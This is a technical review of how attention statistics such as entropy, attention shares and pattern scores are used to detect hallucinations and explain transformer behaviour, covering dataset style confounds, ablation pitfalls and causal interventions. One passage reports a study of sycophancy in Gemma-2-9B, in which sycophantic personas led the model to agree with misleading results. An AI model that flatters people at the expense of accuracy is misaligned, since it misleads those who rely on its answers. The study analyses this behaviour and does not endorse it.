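A detector that relies on one dataset's style should do worse on another. Volodichev and colleagues tuned published attention detectors on each of the six sources that make up HaluBench and tested them on the other five. The score of a simplified version of Lookback Lens fell by 0.15 on average, to 0.51, which is close to guessing. The score of another detector, INTRYGUE, fell by at most 0.01. But INTRYGUE scored between 0.82 and 0.89 on RAGTruth and only about 0.4 on DROP, a set of reading comprehension questions, where it tended to rate supported answers as more suspicious than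 hallucinated ones. No detector scored above 0.53 on FinanceBench, which covers company filings.

It is therefore better to report results for each new dataset separately than to average them. The datasets also have to be independent of each other, and different names don't guarantee this. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets to find out how much of the detectors' success came from how the datasets were built. It treated HaluBench as one of two datasets without the main flaw, on the grounds that models had answered its questions freely. A probe on hidden states scored 0.915 on HaluBench.

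According to Volodichev and colleagues, though, 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 answers come from HaluEval. Before any length matching, word count alone had an AUROC of 0.720 on the whole collection, and a classifier given only the answers' words reached 0.842 on a test split. Much of the 0.915 may therefore come from style. The shared answers could also explain why the same type of probe, trained on HaluEval, transferred better to HaluBench (0.725) than to any other dataset.

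### A second model family

Adeseye and colleagues gave the same TruthfulQA questions to four small models. Mean attention entropy was 2.40 in Gemma-3-1B, 1.97 in Qwen3-1.7B, 1.90 in the DeepSeek model and 1.81 in Llama-3.2-1B. The models' answers differed greatly in length, which confounds most of these comparisons. Length can't explain why Gemma's entropy was higher than Llama's, because entropy tends to rise with length and Gemma's answers were shorter, averaging 133 tokens to Llama's 360.

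The gap is also large compared with the standard deviation of entropy across tokens within each model, which was 0.26 in Gemma and 0.29 in Llama. If the values were normally distributed, a classifier using the entropy at a single token would distinguish the two models with an AUROC of about 0.94.

When a dataset pools answers from several models, an error detector can end up detecting the model family instead of errors. Suppose Gemma gets 60% of the questions wrong and Llama 30%. A statistic that only identified the model would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.65, even if it were unrelated to errors within either model.

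Analysing each model separately, or measuring every head against its own average on neutral text, controls for differences between models. Heads don't correspond across families, so researchers replicating a result in a second family can check for the same direction of effect at a similar depth, but not in the same head numbers. Fine-tuned versions of one model are a weak substitute for a second family, since fine-tuning barely changes the distribution of head scores.

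Testing a second model family doesn't remove bias in the dataset. Entropy separated right from wrong answers on HaluEval in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, but the tests all used the same texts, so any difference in format between right and wrong answers was present in every test.

### What the HaluEval result measures

Aiersilan's best entropy results, an AUROC of about 0.9, came from the first layer on the question-answering part of HaluEval. According to *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), this part contains 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with HotpotQA's correct answer and a false answer generated by language models.

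*Chainpoll* (2023) reports that the dataset's false answers average 66 characters and the correct ones 14. The paper excludes the dataset from its benchmark, partly because a detector could easily separate the answers in a way that wouldn't transfer to natural hallucinations. Volodichev and colleagues describe the correct answers as mostly short names and the false ones as long sentences. They found that word count alone has an AUROC of 0.970, higher than entropy achieved with any of the three models.

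A rise in the maximum possible entropy is probably not the main reason that entropy works here. The 52-character difference is roughly 13 tokens. If the passage and question take up 100 tokens, 13 more raise the maximum by only about 0.12 nats, and passage lengths probably vary by much more than 13 tokens. Normalising the entropy would therefore do little to fix the problem.

A more likely cause is the last token of the answer, where Aiersilan measures entropy. In the first layer, the vector at that position contains information about that token only, because no earlier layer has added anything from the rest of the text. One question in the dataset is whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. The correct answer is a title, so its last token is part of a name, while a false answer written as a sentence would normally end in a full stop. The difference in first-layer entropy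 between correct and false answers may then come mainly from the difference in how a name and a full stop attend to the text.

Aiersilan's explanation that attention concentrates on supporting evidence could be partly right. A first-layer head can match identical tokens, so the last word of a correct name could attend to the same word in the passage. But a false answer ending with a name from the passage would produce the same pattern.

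A simple test would be to rewrite every correct answer as a full sentence with the same structure as the false one, and measure entropy again. If the AUROC stays near 0.9, format isn't the explanation. A quicker test would be to add a full stop to every answer, which would at least make the last token the same.

The same concern applies to probes on hidden states. In *PARALLAX*, a probe's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers instead of reading the supplied ones. This also changes which answers are wrong and how hard the errors are to recognise, so format may not account for the whole fall. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report an AUROC of 0.98 for a baseline that uses only text similarity. That figure is hard to interpret because the published formula compares a question's correct answer with its false one and would give both answers the same score.

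### When a detector can rely on style

Style may be a good signal for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds that wrong answers tend to be longer even when models aren't instructed to hallucinate, and that length alone often matches or beats more sophisticated detectors. For example, a model that lacks a fact may produce extra text to avoid stating it. If the missing knowledge causes the extra length, matching answers by length would remove part of a real effect.

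This is a fair argument as long as the model, prompts and questions stay the same. The AUROC on unmatched answers is then the best estimate of how the detector will perform in use, while the AUROC on matched answers is more relevant to explaining the model. But a new instruction to answer in one sentence, or an update that makes the model's answers longer, could break the detector even if the model's error rate stayed the same. Counting words also takes much less compute than extracting attention weights, so the weights are worth using only if they improve on word count.

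Attention on HaluEval carries information beyond answer length. Volodichev and colleagues matched the dataset's correct and false answers by word count, which left 1,108 of the 10,000 answers and gave length an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Published attention detectors tuned on these answers still scored between 0.81 and 0.93 on held-out ones. The best one measured how strongly selected heads attend to sinks. The test didn't include plain entropy, and two answers with the same number of words can still differ in punctuation and sentence structure.

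In the reinforcement-learning experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, selecting tokens by position or by the model's uncertainty about the next token did not reproduce the results of selecting them by attention entropy. Neither control accounts for wording, so wording could still explain part of the results.

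## Testing whether concentration causes the behaviour

If a detector still works on answers matched for length and format, its signal reflects more than style, but this doesn't show that focused or diffuse attention caused the answers. Testing that requires an experiment that changes the concentration, and most interventions on attention change other things too. The table lists the main tests, roughly from weakest to strongest. "Location" means which tokens receive the weight.

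| Test | What it changes | What a clear effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Compare attention between conditions | Nothing | Attention and behaviour vary together |
| Remove a head | The head's whole output | The model uses the head |
| Give every token equal weight | Concentration and location | The model uses the head's attention pattern |
| Shuffle the weights | Location | It matters which tokens the head reads |
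| Focus attention on random tokens | Concentration and location | Focus can matter even on arbitrary tokens |
| Vary concentration and location separately | One at a time | How much each contributes |

### Large shifts in attention

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used fine-tuning to test the common assumption that the places where attention changes most matter most. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For each layer, they measured how far the attention distributions had moved from those of the original model. They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the task, using a gradient-based approximation to activation patching, and added up the scores of the top 400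 connections by layer.

The layers whose attention changed most did not necessarily have the highest importance scores, and Li and colleagues describe the correlation as weak. A patching test supported the scores fairly well. Patching corrupted activations into the top 400 connections cut performance by 79% to 86%, depending on the model and task, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. However, comparing attention change with importance layer by layer is coarse, because one important head could change a great deal while the other heads in its layer barely change.

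In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared individual attention heads in Gemma-2-9B to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. The model responded to 948 situations that create pressure to agree, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading results. System prompts gave it either a neutral persona or one of three sycophantic ones. Under all three sycophantic personas, head 12 in layer 26 (L26H12) showed the largest shift in attention, but removing the head barely changed the model's output. Jain and colleagues conclude that the shift is a consequence, not a cause, of a sycophantic state already present in the residual stream.

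By contrast, L30H7 did not stand out on any of six descriptive metrics, including entropy. Yet it had the most sycophancy-specific effect when removed, out of the 96 heads tested.

### Two equally focused heads

The study of TabPFN-2.5 by Gupta and colleagues bears more directly on concentration, because it compares two heads with the same entropy. TabPFN-2.5 predicts missing values in tables, and each layer has three heads that move information between columns. In one task, the model had to predict a × b + c, where a, b and c were the other columns.

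In the first layer, Head 0 and Head 2 both had a normalised entropy of 0.22. The heads had only four positions to attend to, so this corresponds to about 1.4 effective positions. Ablating Head 2 changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, while ablating Head 0 had almost no effect. In a second task with 35 positions, the two heads had entropies of 0.22 and 0.24, and again only ablating Head 2 had a sizeable effect (0.066).

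Gupta and colleagues conclude that selective attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. Their results support "not sufficient", but "necessary" is doubtful because a diffuse head can apparently matter more than a focused one. In the second task, Head 1's normalised entropy was at least 0.63 at all five layers they report, yet ablating it in layer 17 changed the prediction by 0.035 standard deviations. Ablating Head 0, the focused head, changed it by no more than 0.023 in any layer.

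The layers don't match well either. Of the reported layers, Head 2 was most focused in layer 6 in both tasks, but ablating it had the largest effect in layer 0 in one task and layer 16 in the other. Activation patching gives entropy somewhat more support. When the researchers corrupted an input in the first task and then restored Head 2's normal output, the prediction recovered most when they restored it in layer 6. But restoring Head 0 in layer 13 worked equally well, and that is far from the layer where Head 0 was most focused.

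Even Head 2's large effect in the first layer can't be attributed to its low entropy, because ablation removes everything the head does, not just the concentration of its attention.

### How ablation goes wrong

An ablation can also fail to show whether a model uses a head at all. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) demonstrates several of the problems on GPT-2 small.

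One mistake is removing something other than the intended head. The model places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side and multiplies them by an output matrix. Suppose a layer has two heads that output 2 and 3, and the matrix turns these into their sum and difference, (5, −1). To remove the first head, an experimenter must set the 2 to zero before the matrix is applied, which gives (3, −3). Setting the first entry to zero afterwards gives (0, −1), which removes only part of each head's contribution.

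Huang found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences. In the test task, the model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and must produce the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the wrong and right methods had a correlation of only 0.057. The two methods had no heads in common among their five most important.

The choice of metric can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small answered 0% of a set of addition problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task, it scored 99.5%, but an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its top choice. The log-probability of the correct answer avoids both problems because it can fall even when accuracy stays the same.

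Ablations also need matched controls, since removing almost any component does some damage. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers, so these five matter to the task.

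These heads may not be specific to copying, however, because ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the right answers to the addition problems by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the two tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a larger repeat of the experiment (p = 0.274). A claim about focused heads would need another control group of diffuse heads from the same layers with similar output norms.

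Removing an important head can also have little effect, because a backup head may perform the same function in its place. A null result for one head therefore doesn't rule out a role for its attention. This redundancy could be why removing L26H12 did so little in Gemma.

Removing two heads together can test whether they are redundant. Jain and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much each ablation changed Gemma's next-token probabilities. For one sycophantic persona, removing L22H10 gave a divergence of 0.005, removing L22H11 gave 0.011, and removing both gave 0.004. They call this pair strongly redundant, but if each head were a backup for the other, removing both should give a larger divergence than the two separate divergences added together. Removing both instead had less effect than removing L22H11 alone, which suggests that the two heads partly cancel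 each other out.

They also describe L22H3 and L22H9 as working together, because removing both gave a KL divergence of 0.032, while the divergences from removing each one separately sum to 0.018. The same result could occur if the two heads' effects simply add, because KL divergence grows with the square of the change when changes are small. If two heads push the output equally far in the same direction, removing both gives twice the sum of their separate divergences.

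### Equal weights

Replacing a head's attention weights with equal ones is a more specific test than ablation, because the head still averages the same value vectors. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) did this in Geneformer, a transformer that processes a cell's active genes as if they were words. Some biologists take attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

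Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory relationships, then replaced the attention weights in the top heads with equal ones. Kendiukhov measured how well the model's attention predicted which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses another gene. The AUROC was 0.704 before the change, 0.704 after changing the top five heads, and 0.703 after changing the top ten. The interventions did take effect, since they measurably changed the model's internal vectors.

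Neither the concentration nor the location of attention in these heads appears to matter to the prediction, but the scoring method may guarantee much of this result. Kendiukhov computes the AUROC from attention weights, apparently those in layer 13, and later computation in the model cannot change those weights. That would explain why neither ablating all 18 heads in layer 14 nor removing the feed-forward blocks in layers 13 to 15 changed the AUROC at all. Attention matched known relationships best in the later layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may have been in layers too late to affect the score.

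The study also ablated a set of heads with entropy matched to that of the five top-ranked heads. This lowered the AUROC by 0.004, a small but statistically significant drop, while ablating the top-ranked heads had no significant effect. Heads with similar entropy can therefore differ in importance in this study too, although the difference could be due to their layers.

If giving a head equal attention weights changes a model's behaviour, the cause is still ambiguous. A head that put 0.9 of its weight on the answer to a question loses both its concentration and most of its access to the answer, and either loss could explain the change.

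### Shuffled weights

Shuffling a head's attention weights among the visible tokens leaves all three concentration statistics unchanged, so any effect must come from which tokens receive which weights. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace used this test in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) on recurrent networks that answer questions or classify texts and have a single attention distribution over the words. After training, they shuffled the attention weights many times for each text, kept the rest of the network fixed, and measured how much the prediction changed.

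On many datasets, shuffling the attention weights typically changed the prediction only slightly, even for texts in which one word had most of the weight. On a medical dataset, however, shuffling often changed the prediction for patients whose notes indicated diabetes, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive. Jain and Wallace also searched for attention distributions that differed as much as possible from the learned one but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they usually found some. Kadem and Zheng take this to mean that several attention patterns can implement the same computation, so observing one of them doesn't show that it was necessary.

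These results provide little evidence about concentration, although they are often cited against using attention statistics at all. If shuffling the attention weights barely changes a prediction, the location of the weight didn't matter much. Concentration could still have mattered, because shuffling leaves it unchanged. The search for alternative distributions did allow concentration to vary, but it changed location at the same time.

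The type of network is probably another reason the effects were small. A recurrent network passes information along the text before it applies attention, so the vector for each word already reflects its neighbours. Attending to the wrong position can therefore still retrieve much of the right information. The same applies to a transformer, except in its first layer.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights imposed afterwards may be ones it would never produce. They also argued that a decision can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second attention distribution that gives the same prediction doesn't make the first a bad explanation.

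"Attention is not not Explanation" tested how much learned attention weights matter. On several of the datasets, networks trained with the weights kept equal performed almost as well as networks that learned them. Those tasks don't need learned attention, so they are poor places to test whether it explains a model's predictions. Another experiment used a network's learned weights to guide a simpler model that looked at each word separately. The simpler model did better with the learned weights than with equal ones, so the learned weights contained information about which words were important.

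Kadem and Zheng credit the reply with separating plausible explanations, which match human intuition, from faithful ones, which correctly predict the effect of an intervention. Attention focused on a sensible word is highly plausible, but the shuffling results show why its faithfulness has to be tested for each model and task.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model with equal attention weights, which tests whether the task can be solved without learned attention. The Geneformer study instead imposed equal weights on a model that was already trained, which tests whether that particular model relies on learned attention.

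### Sharp attention in random places

The most direct evidence that concentration itself has an effect comes from an experiment on visual reasoning. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Before answering, these models generate several latent tokens (vectors rather than words) between two marker tokens. Developers usually assume that the latent tokens store visual evidence.

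Guo and colleagues found little sign of this. Replacing the latent vectors with zeros, noise or fixed values changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. But in four of the six models, attention to the image was much more concentrated at the latent tokens than at the answer's tokens. In these models, the largest gap in entropy ranged from 1.90 to 2.43 and occurred in layers 25 to 27. If the paper uses natural logarithms, the answer's tokens spread their attention over roughly 7 to 11 times as many effective image positions as the latent tokens did.

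To test whether focused attention could improve the answers, they took questions from V*, a benchmark about small details in large images. They kept only those that a model answered correctly with its latent tokens and incorrectly without them. They then ran the model without latent tokens and changed how the answer's tokens divided their attention over the image, in the layers with the largest entropy gap. The total weight on the image stayed the same. There were three versions:

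- **Transplanted:** the distribution the model had used at its latent tokens.
- **Random:** a distribution with the same entropy, but focused on random locations.
- **Correct region:** attention on the part of the image that contains the answer.

The table shows the share of questions that each version recovered, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. MVH, shown at two stages, is the researchers' own training method, and ILVR is an earlier method.

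| Model | Questions | Transplanted | Random | Correct region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47% (33–62) | 42% (28–56) | 60% (46–73) |
| MVH-RL | 18 | 39% (17–61) | 33% (13–56) | 56% (33–78) |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36% (26–47) | 33% (23–44) | 49% (38–60) |

Focusing attention on random places in the image recovered 33% to 42% of the questions, almost as many as the model's own distribution did. This suggests that concentration itself is a cause, since random focus should have achieved little if focused attention helped only by picking out the right part of the image. Concentration may help because averaging fewer value vectors gives a longer output vector, which has more influence on later layers.

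The transplanted and random versions did not differ reliably. The gaps of 3 to 6 percentage points come from only two questions in MVH-SFT, one in MVH-RL and two in ILVR-Stage1. All three confidence intervals for the difference include zero, but they also extend to an advantage of 11 to 23 points for the transplanted version, so, as Guo and colleagues say, the result doesn't establish that the two are equivalent. Judging by the width of the intervals, detecting a 5-point difference reliably would take roughly 400 to 450 questions per model. The sample sizes are also a little unclear, because another table in the paper lists 18, 7 and 48 questions for what seems to be the same selection.

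A more serious problem is that the experiment has no condition with diffuse attention. The model gets every question in the sample wrong without intervention, so any disturbance that changes its answers will correct some of them. With four options, a model that abandoned its wrong answer and picked one of the other three at random would be right a third of the time. In two of the models, concentrating attention on random locations corrected exactly a third of the questions (6 of 18 and 26 of 78). Concentration could therefore have helped those models no more than guessing again would have.

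Testing an equally large change that makes attention more diffuse would help settle this, because it should recover fewer questions if concentration is what helps. It would also help to apply the same interventions to questions the model already answers correctly and count how many it then gets wrong.

The evidence that location matters is somewhat stronger. Attention on the correct region recovered 15 to 22 points more than attention on random locations, and in two of the models the confidence interval for the correct region lies entirely above one third. However, the paper describes only the random version as matched in entropy, so the correct-region version may also have differed in concentration.

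The experiment also tests only whether focused attention is enough for a correct answer, not whether it is necessary. When the researchers kept the two markers but deleted the latent tokens between them, all three models still answered every V* question of this kind correctly. Two other models, trained with the Monet method, had similar accuracy even though their largest entropy gaps were only 0.38 and 0.61.

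### Separating concentration from location

A better experiment would vary concentration and location independently on the same questions. Suppose a language model answers questions about a passage in which one 20-token sentence contains the answer and another 20-token sentence is irrelevant. At the position where the model starts its answer, the experimenter redistributes the attention weight that selected heads place on the passage. There are four conditions, because the experimenter moves the weight to either the relevant or the irrelevant sentence and divides it equally among either 2 randomly chosen tokens or all 20.

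The weight on the attention sink and on everything else outside the passage stays the same. The experimenter repeats the two-token versions with many random choices and averages the results. Every token in a sentence then receives the same average weight in the focused and diffuse versions, so neither version has the advantage of placing more weight on the answer.

With invented results, the share of correct answers might look like this:

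| | Relevant sentence | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 70% | 50% |
| 20 tokens | 60% | 40% |

Here concentration adds 10 percentage points in either sentence, and directing attention to the relevant sentence adds 20 points at either level of concentration, so each has its own effect. If the top row were instead 75% and 30%, with the bottom row unchanged, concentration would add 15 points in the relevant sentence and subtract 10 in the irrelevant one. Its average effect would be only 2.5 points, which would hide how much the effect depends on where the attention goes.

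Focused attention also tends to lengthen a head's output, here by a factor of about three if the value vectors are equally long and at right angles. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with each head's output rescaled to its original length. If the effect of concentration disappears, the model was responding to the length of the head's output, and changing that length in any other way could produce the same effect.

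The sample should include questions the model originally answered correctly and questions it got wrong, and the outcome should include the log-probability of the right answer. The experimenter should use separate questions to choose the heads, and should apply the same changes to other heads in the same layers. Running a head's original weights through the same code should leave the model's output unchanged. Guo and colleagues ran a check of this kind when they swapped latent vectors between questions, and accuracy changed by no more than 1.8 points.

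The size of the change matters too. Dividing the redistributed weight evenly among 2 tokens instead of 20 lowers its entropy by 2.3 nats. If the entropy of the same heads differs by only 0.1 nats between right and wrong answers in normal use, an effect that appears only after a 2.3-nat change can't explain that difference. Dividing the weight among 20, 18, 16 and 14 tokens would test steps of 0.1 to 0.13 nats.

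## Measuring where attention goes and why

Entropy, the Gini coefficient and the maximum weight don't show which tokens receive a head's attention. Finding out takes the least computation with a routing measure, such as the share of weight that the head places on the question or a supplied passage. This takes no more computation than entropy, but the researcher has to decide in advance which tokens matter.

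### Attention shares in tool-using agents

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) tested such shares alongside concentration statistics in agents, which are language models that work through a task over several turns by calling software tools and reading the results. The goal was to score each turn as right or wrong, so that training could reward good turns as well as good final answers.

Good turns are harder to identify when the conversation already contains a mistake. If an agent has misread a tool's output, a later turn that builds on the misreading fits the conversation, while one that corrects it does not. Kim and colleagues tested this case by having GPT-4o-mini insert a plausible error into an earlier turn of each conversation. Probes on hidden states did no better than chance at ranking corrections above turns that repeated the error, while a probe on attention statistics did well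 above chance.

Their detector, PAIR, therefore uses attention to correct the score of a hidden-state probe. It takes four statistics from each head: the maximum weight, the standard deviation of the weights, the share of weight on earlier context and the share on the current turn. Kim and colleagues compared these by retraining the correcting classifier on every subset. The table shows the AUROC for each statistic alone and for the full set. The ranges on GTA are based on their statement that each of the two shares was within 0.005 of the best single statistic. The range on ToolBench runs from the worst single statistic to the best.

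| Statistics used | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.885 | 0.749 |
| Maximum weight | 0.908 | 0.749–0.822 |
| Share on earlier context | 0.903–0.908 | 0.822 |
| Share on current turn | 0.903–0.908 | 0.822 |
| All four | 0.910 | 0.824 |

The maximum weight did best on GTA, but the two shares were the most consistent across both benchmarks. According to Kim and colleagues, this is because attention can be equally sharp in a correct repair and in a turn that repeats an error, so the two differ in which part of the context the model uses.

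The two shares carry the same information, however, because every visible token belongs either to the earlier context or to the current turn, so the shares add up to one. The standard deviation is also a poor measure of concentration because it depends heavily on the number of visible positions. For a head with all its weight on one token, it is about 0.10 with 100 positions and 0.03 with 1,000. In the same paper, the entropy method of Ostmeier and colleagues scored slightly higher than the routing measure Lookback Lens, with 0.882 against 0.875 on GTA and 0.756 against 0.730 on ToolBench. The evidence for routing over concentration is therefore weaker than it appears from the table, and it comes from only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

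Attention shares need some of the same corrections as entropy. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 900 earlier tokens and 100 current ones, its share on earlier context is 0.9 only because there are more earlier tokens. Dividing each share by its number of tokens, as Merrill and Srivastava's grounding ratio does, fixes this. An attention sink at the first token also counts as earlier context, so an idle head can appear to be using the conversation. A single share for all earlier context also can't separate attention to the user's request from attention to the mistaken turn. Splitting it would test Kim and colleagues' explanation more directly.

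### Scoring a known pattern

A pattern score is more specific than a share, because it specifies the token that a head should attend to at each position and averages the weight there. The best-known example is the induction score, which measures how strongly a head attends to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) computes it by giving a model a list of N tokens twice in a row:

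I = Σᵢ a(i, i − N + 1) / (N − 1)

Here a(i, j) is the weight that position i places on position j, and the sum runs from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1. In the text "red dog sun hat red dog sun hat", N is 4, and an induction head at the second "red" should attend to the first "dog". If the weights on the correct tokens are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 at the second "red", "dog" and "sun", the score is 0.8. A head that always attends to the preceding token could have the same entropy, but its score would be close to 0.

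A high induction score doesn't show that the model depends on the head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small models and found top induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. In OPT-125M and two Pythia models, removing the top head damaged copying significantly more than removing random heads did, but in the GPT-2 models the effect was weak or not significant.

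The score also doesn't measure what the head copies once it has found the right token. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) therefore adds a measure of how much the head's output pushes the model toward predicting the token it should copy. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a score based only on matching attention was worse at finding the training examples that strengthen induction heads than one that included the head's output.

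Each attention pattern needs its own score. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) studies heads in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B that copy whole concepts rather than single tokens. These heads tend to score highly on a separate measure of attention to the last token of a word, and only a few heads in each model copy both concepts and tokens.

### Using the maximum weight to find examples

A researcher who doesn't yet have a pattern in mind can use the maximum weight to find places worth inspecting. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that groups examples from a large body of text by the maximum weight a head reaches in them. The researcher then looks at what the head attends to in each group. This use of the maximum weight is sound because it doesn't assume that focused attention is good or important, only that the statistic can pick out moments when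 the head is doing something distinctive.

In one poem, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku had its highest maximum weight at "gleam", where it attended to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction couldn't explain this, because "gleam" hadn't appeared before. The head had matched the sound of the two words and then copied the line break.

Other heads match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, or the first items of two lists. The induction score only counts repeats of the same token, so it misses these matches. Luger and colleagues find that such loose matching is more common in later layers, so a low induction score there is weak evidence that a head doesn't perform induction.

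Inspecting examples can also show that one head attends in several different patterns. One early head attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from one line break to the previous one. An average over the head would mix all three. The examples still didn't reveal the full rule. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

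Behaviours that spread attention over many tokens never reach the top of a list sorted by maximum weight, while attention sinks may fill it. It helps to exclude sinks and to sample from several ranges of maximum weight, not only the highest.

The attended token can also be misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The head seems to link places that don't belong together, but a measure of attention to place names would have missed this.

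### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Luger and colleagues used QK (query-key) attribution to find out which information at "a" attracted the attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to explain why a head attends where it does. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

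The query and the key are linear functions of the vectors at their positions, so the attention score is bilinear: doubling every part of either vector doubles it. If both vectors are sums of features, multiplying out the dot product gives one term for each pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* writes out the expansion, which in simplified notation is

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ yⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + remaining terms

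Here xᵢ is the activity of feature i at the attending position, and yⱼ is the activity of feature j at the attended position. The vectors qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key that features i and j, respectively, would produce alone, and d is their dimension. The remaining terms come from constant biases and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". Two kinds of feature pair contribute to the attention from "Mary" to "Sue". The table illustrates them with invented numbers. Each feature's activity is in brackets, and the last number in each product is qᵢ · kⱼ / √d.

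| Feature at "Mary" | "Follows Mary" at "Sue" (3) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The four contributions add up to a score of 4.5. Most of it comes from the exact match with "Mary", and 1.6 comes from the shared idea of an aunt or uncle. Removing the second feature from "Sue" would lower the score by 1.8 and divide the weight on "Sue" relative to any other token by exp(1.8), or about 6. Entropy doesn't show this breakdown, because a different set of features with the same total would produce the same weights.

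In the case study most relevant to detecting errors, Kamath and colleagues ask the same model whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", but answers "No" if the question says "red". The researchers found two groups of heads that check directly whether the colour matches the object, although they had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one. One group attends from the colour word to "banana" when the two match, and the other does so when they don't. "Yellow" raises the first group's attention scores and lowers the second's, and "red" does the opposite.

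They tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries. The first group of heads then attended less to "banana" and the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took a larger intervention. The same heads also seemed to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23.

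A true and a false statement could produce the same amount of focused attention in different heads, so mean entropy across those heads might be the same for both. A classifier with one input per head could detect the difference, but it couldn't show what the heads were comparing.

QK attribution explains attention scores rather than weights. A score of 4.5 leads to a large weight only if the other tokens score lower, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the most important competing tokens. The basic formula also leaves out the position-dependent rotation that many models apply to queries and keys. Reconstruction errors can also hide part of the explanation. In a multiple-choice question, the researchers found that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but these errors kept them from fully tracing how the model computed it.

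The method normally requires trained autoencoders. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) proposes a way to find matching query and key features without them.

### Behaviours spread over several heads

Researchers usually apply these measures to individual heads. A single head may be the wrong unit of analysis if the model uses attention superposition, in which one attention behaviour is spread over several heads and each head takes part in several behaviours.

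For example, suppose two heads read the same information from each token, but the second head's output matrix reverses its sign. The first head places 0.6 of its weight on "Colosseum" and 0.4 on "Louvre", while the second places 0.4 on "Louvre" and 0.6 on a sink with a value vector of zero. The contributions from "Louvre" cancel out, so the heads' combined output contains only information from "Colosseum". But the mean of their entropies is 0.67 nats, and the entropy of their mean weights is 1.09 nats. Neither value shows that the combined output depends on a single token.

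He, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for behaviours spread over several attention heads by training a replacement for each attention layer (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*). In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replaced the original 12 in each layer, with only 64 active at each token. About 25% of the learned behaviours were spread over several original heads. For example, copying the word "you" was divided almost equally between two induction heads.

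In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared learned features that could combine several heads with features restricted to one. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They treat this as moderate evidence for superposition. That caution seems right, since a more flexible model would tend to fit better anyway.

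Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) provide a causal test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into simple parts that can span attention heads. Removing one part of a layer's query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query parts had no distinguishable effect. Ablating a single head would have removed only a fraction of this behaviour.

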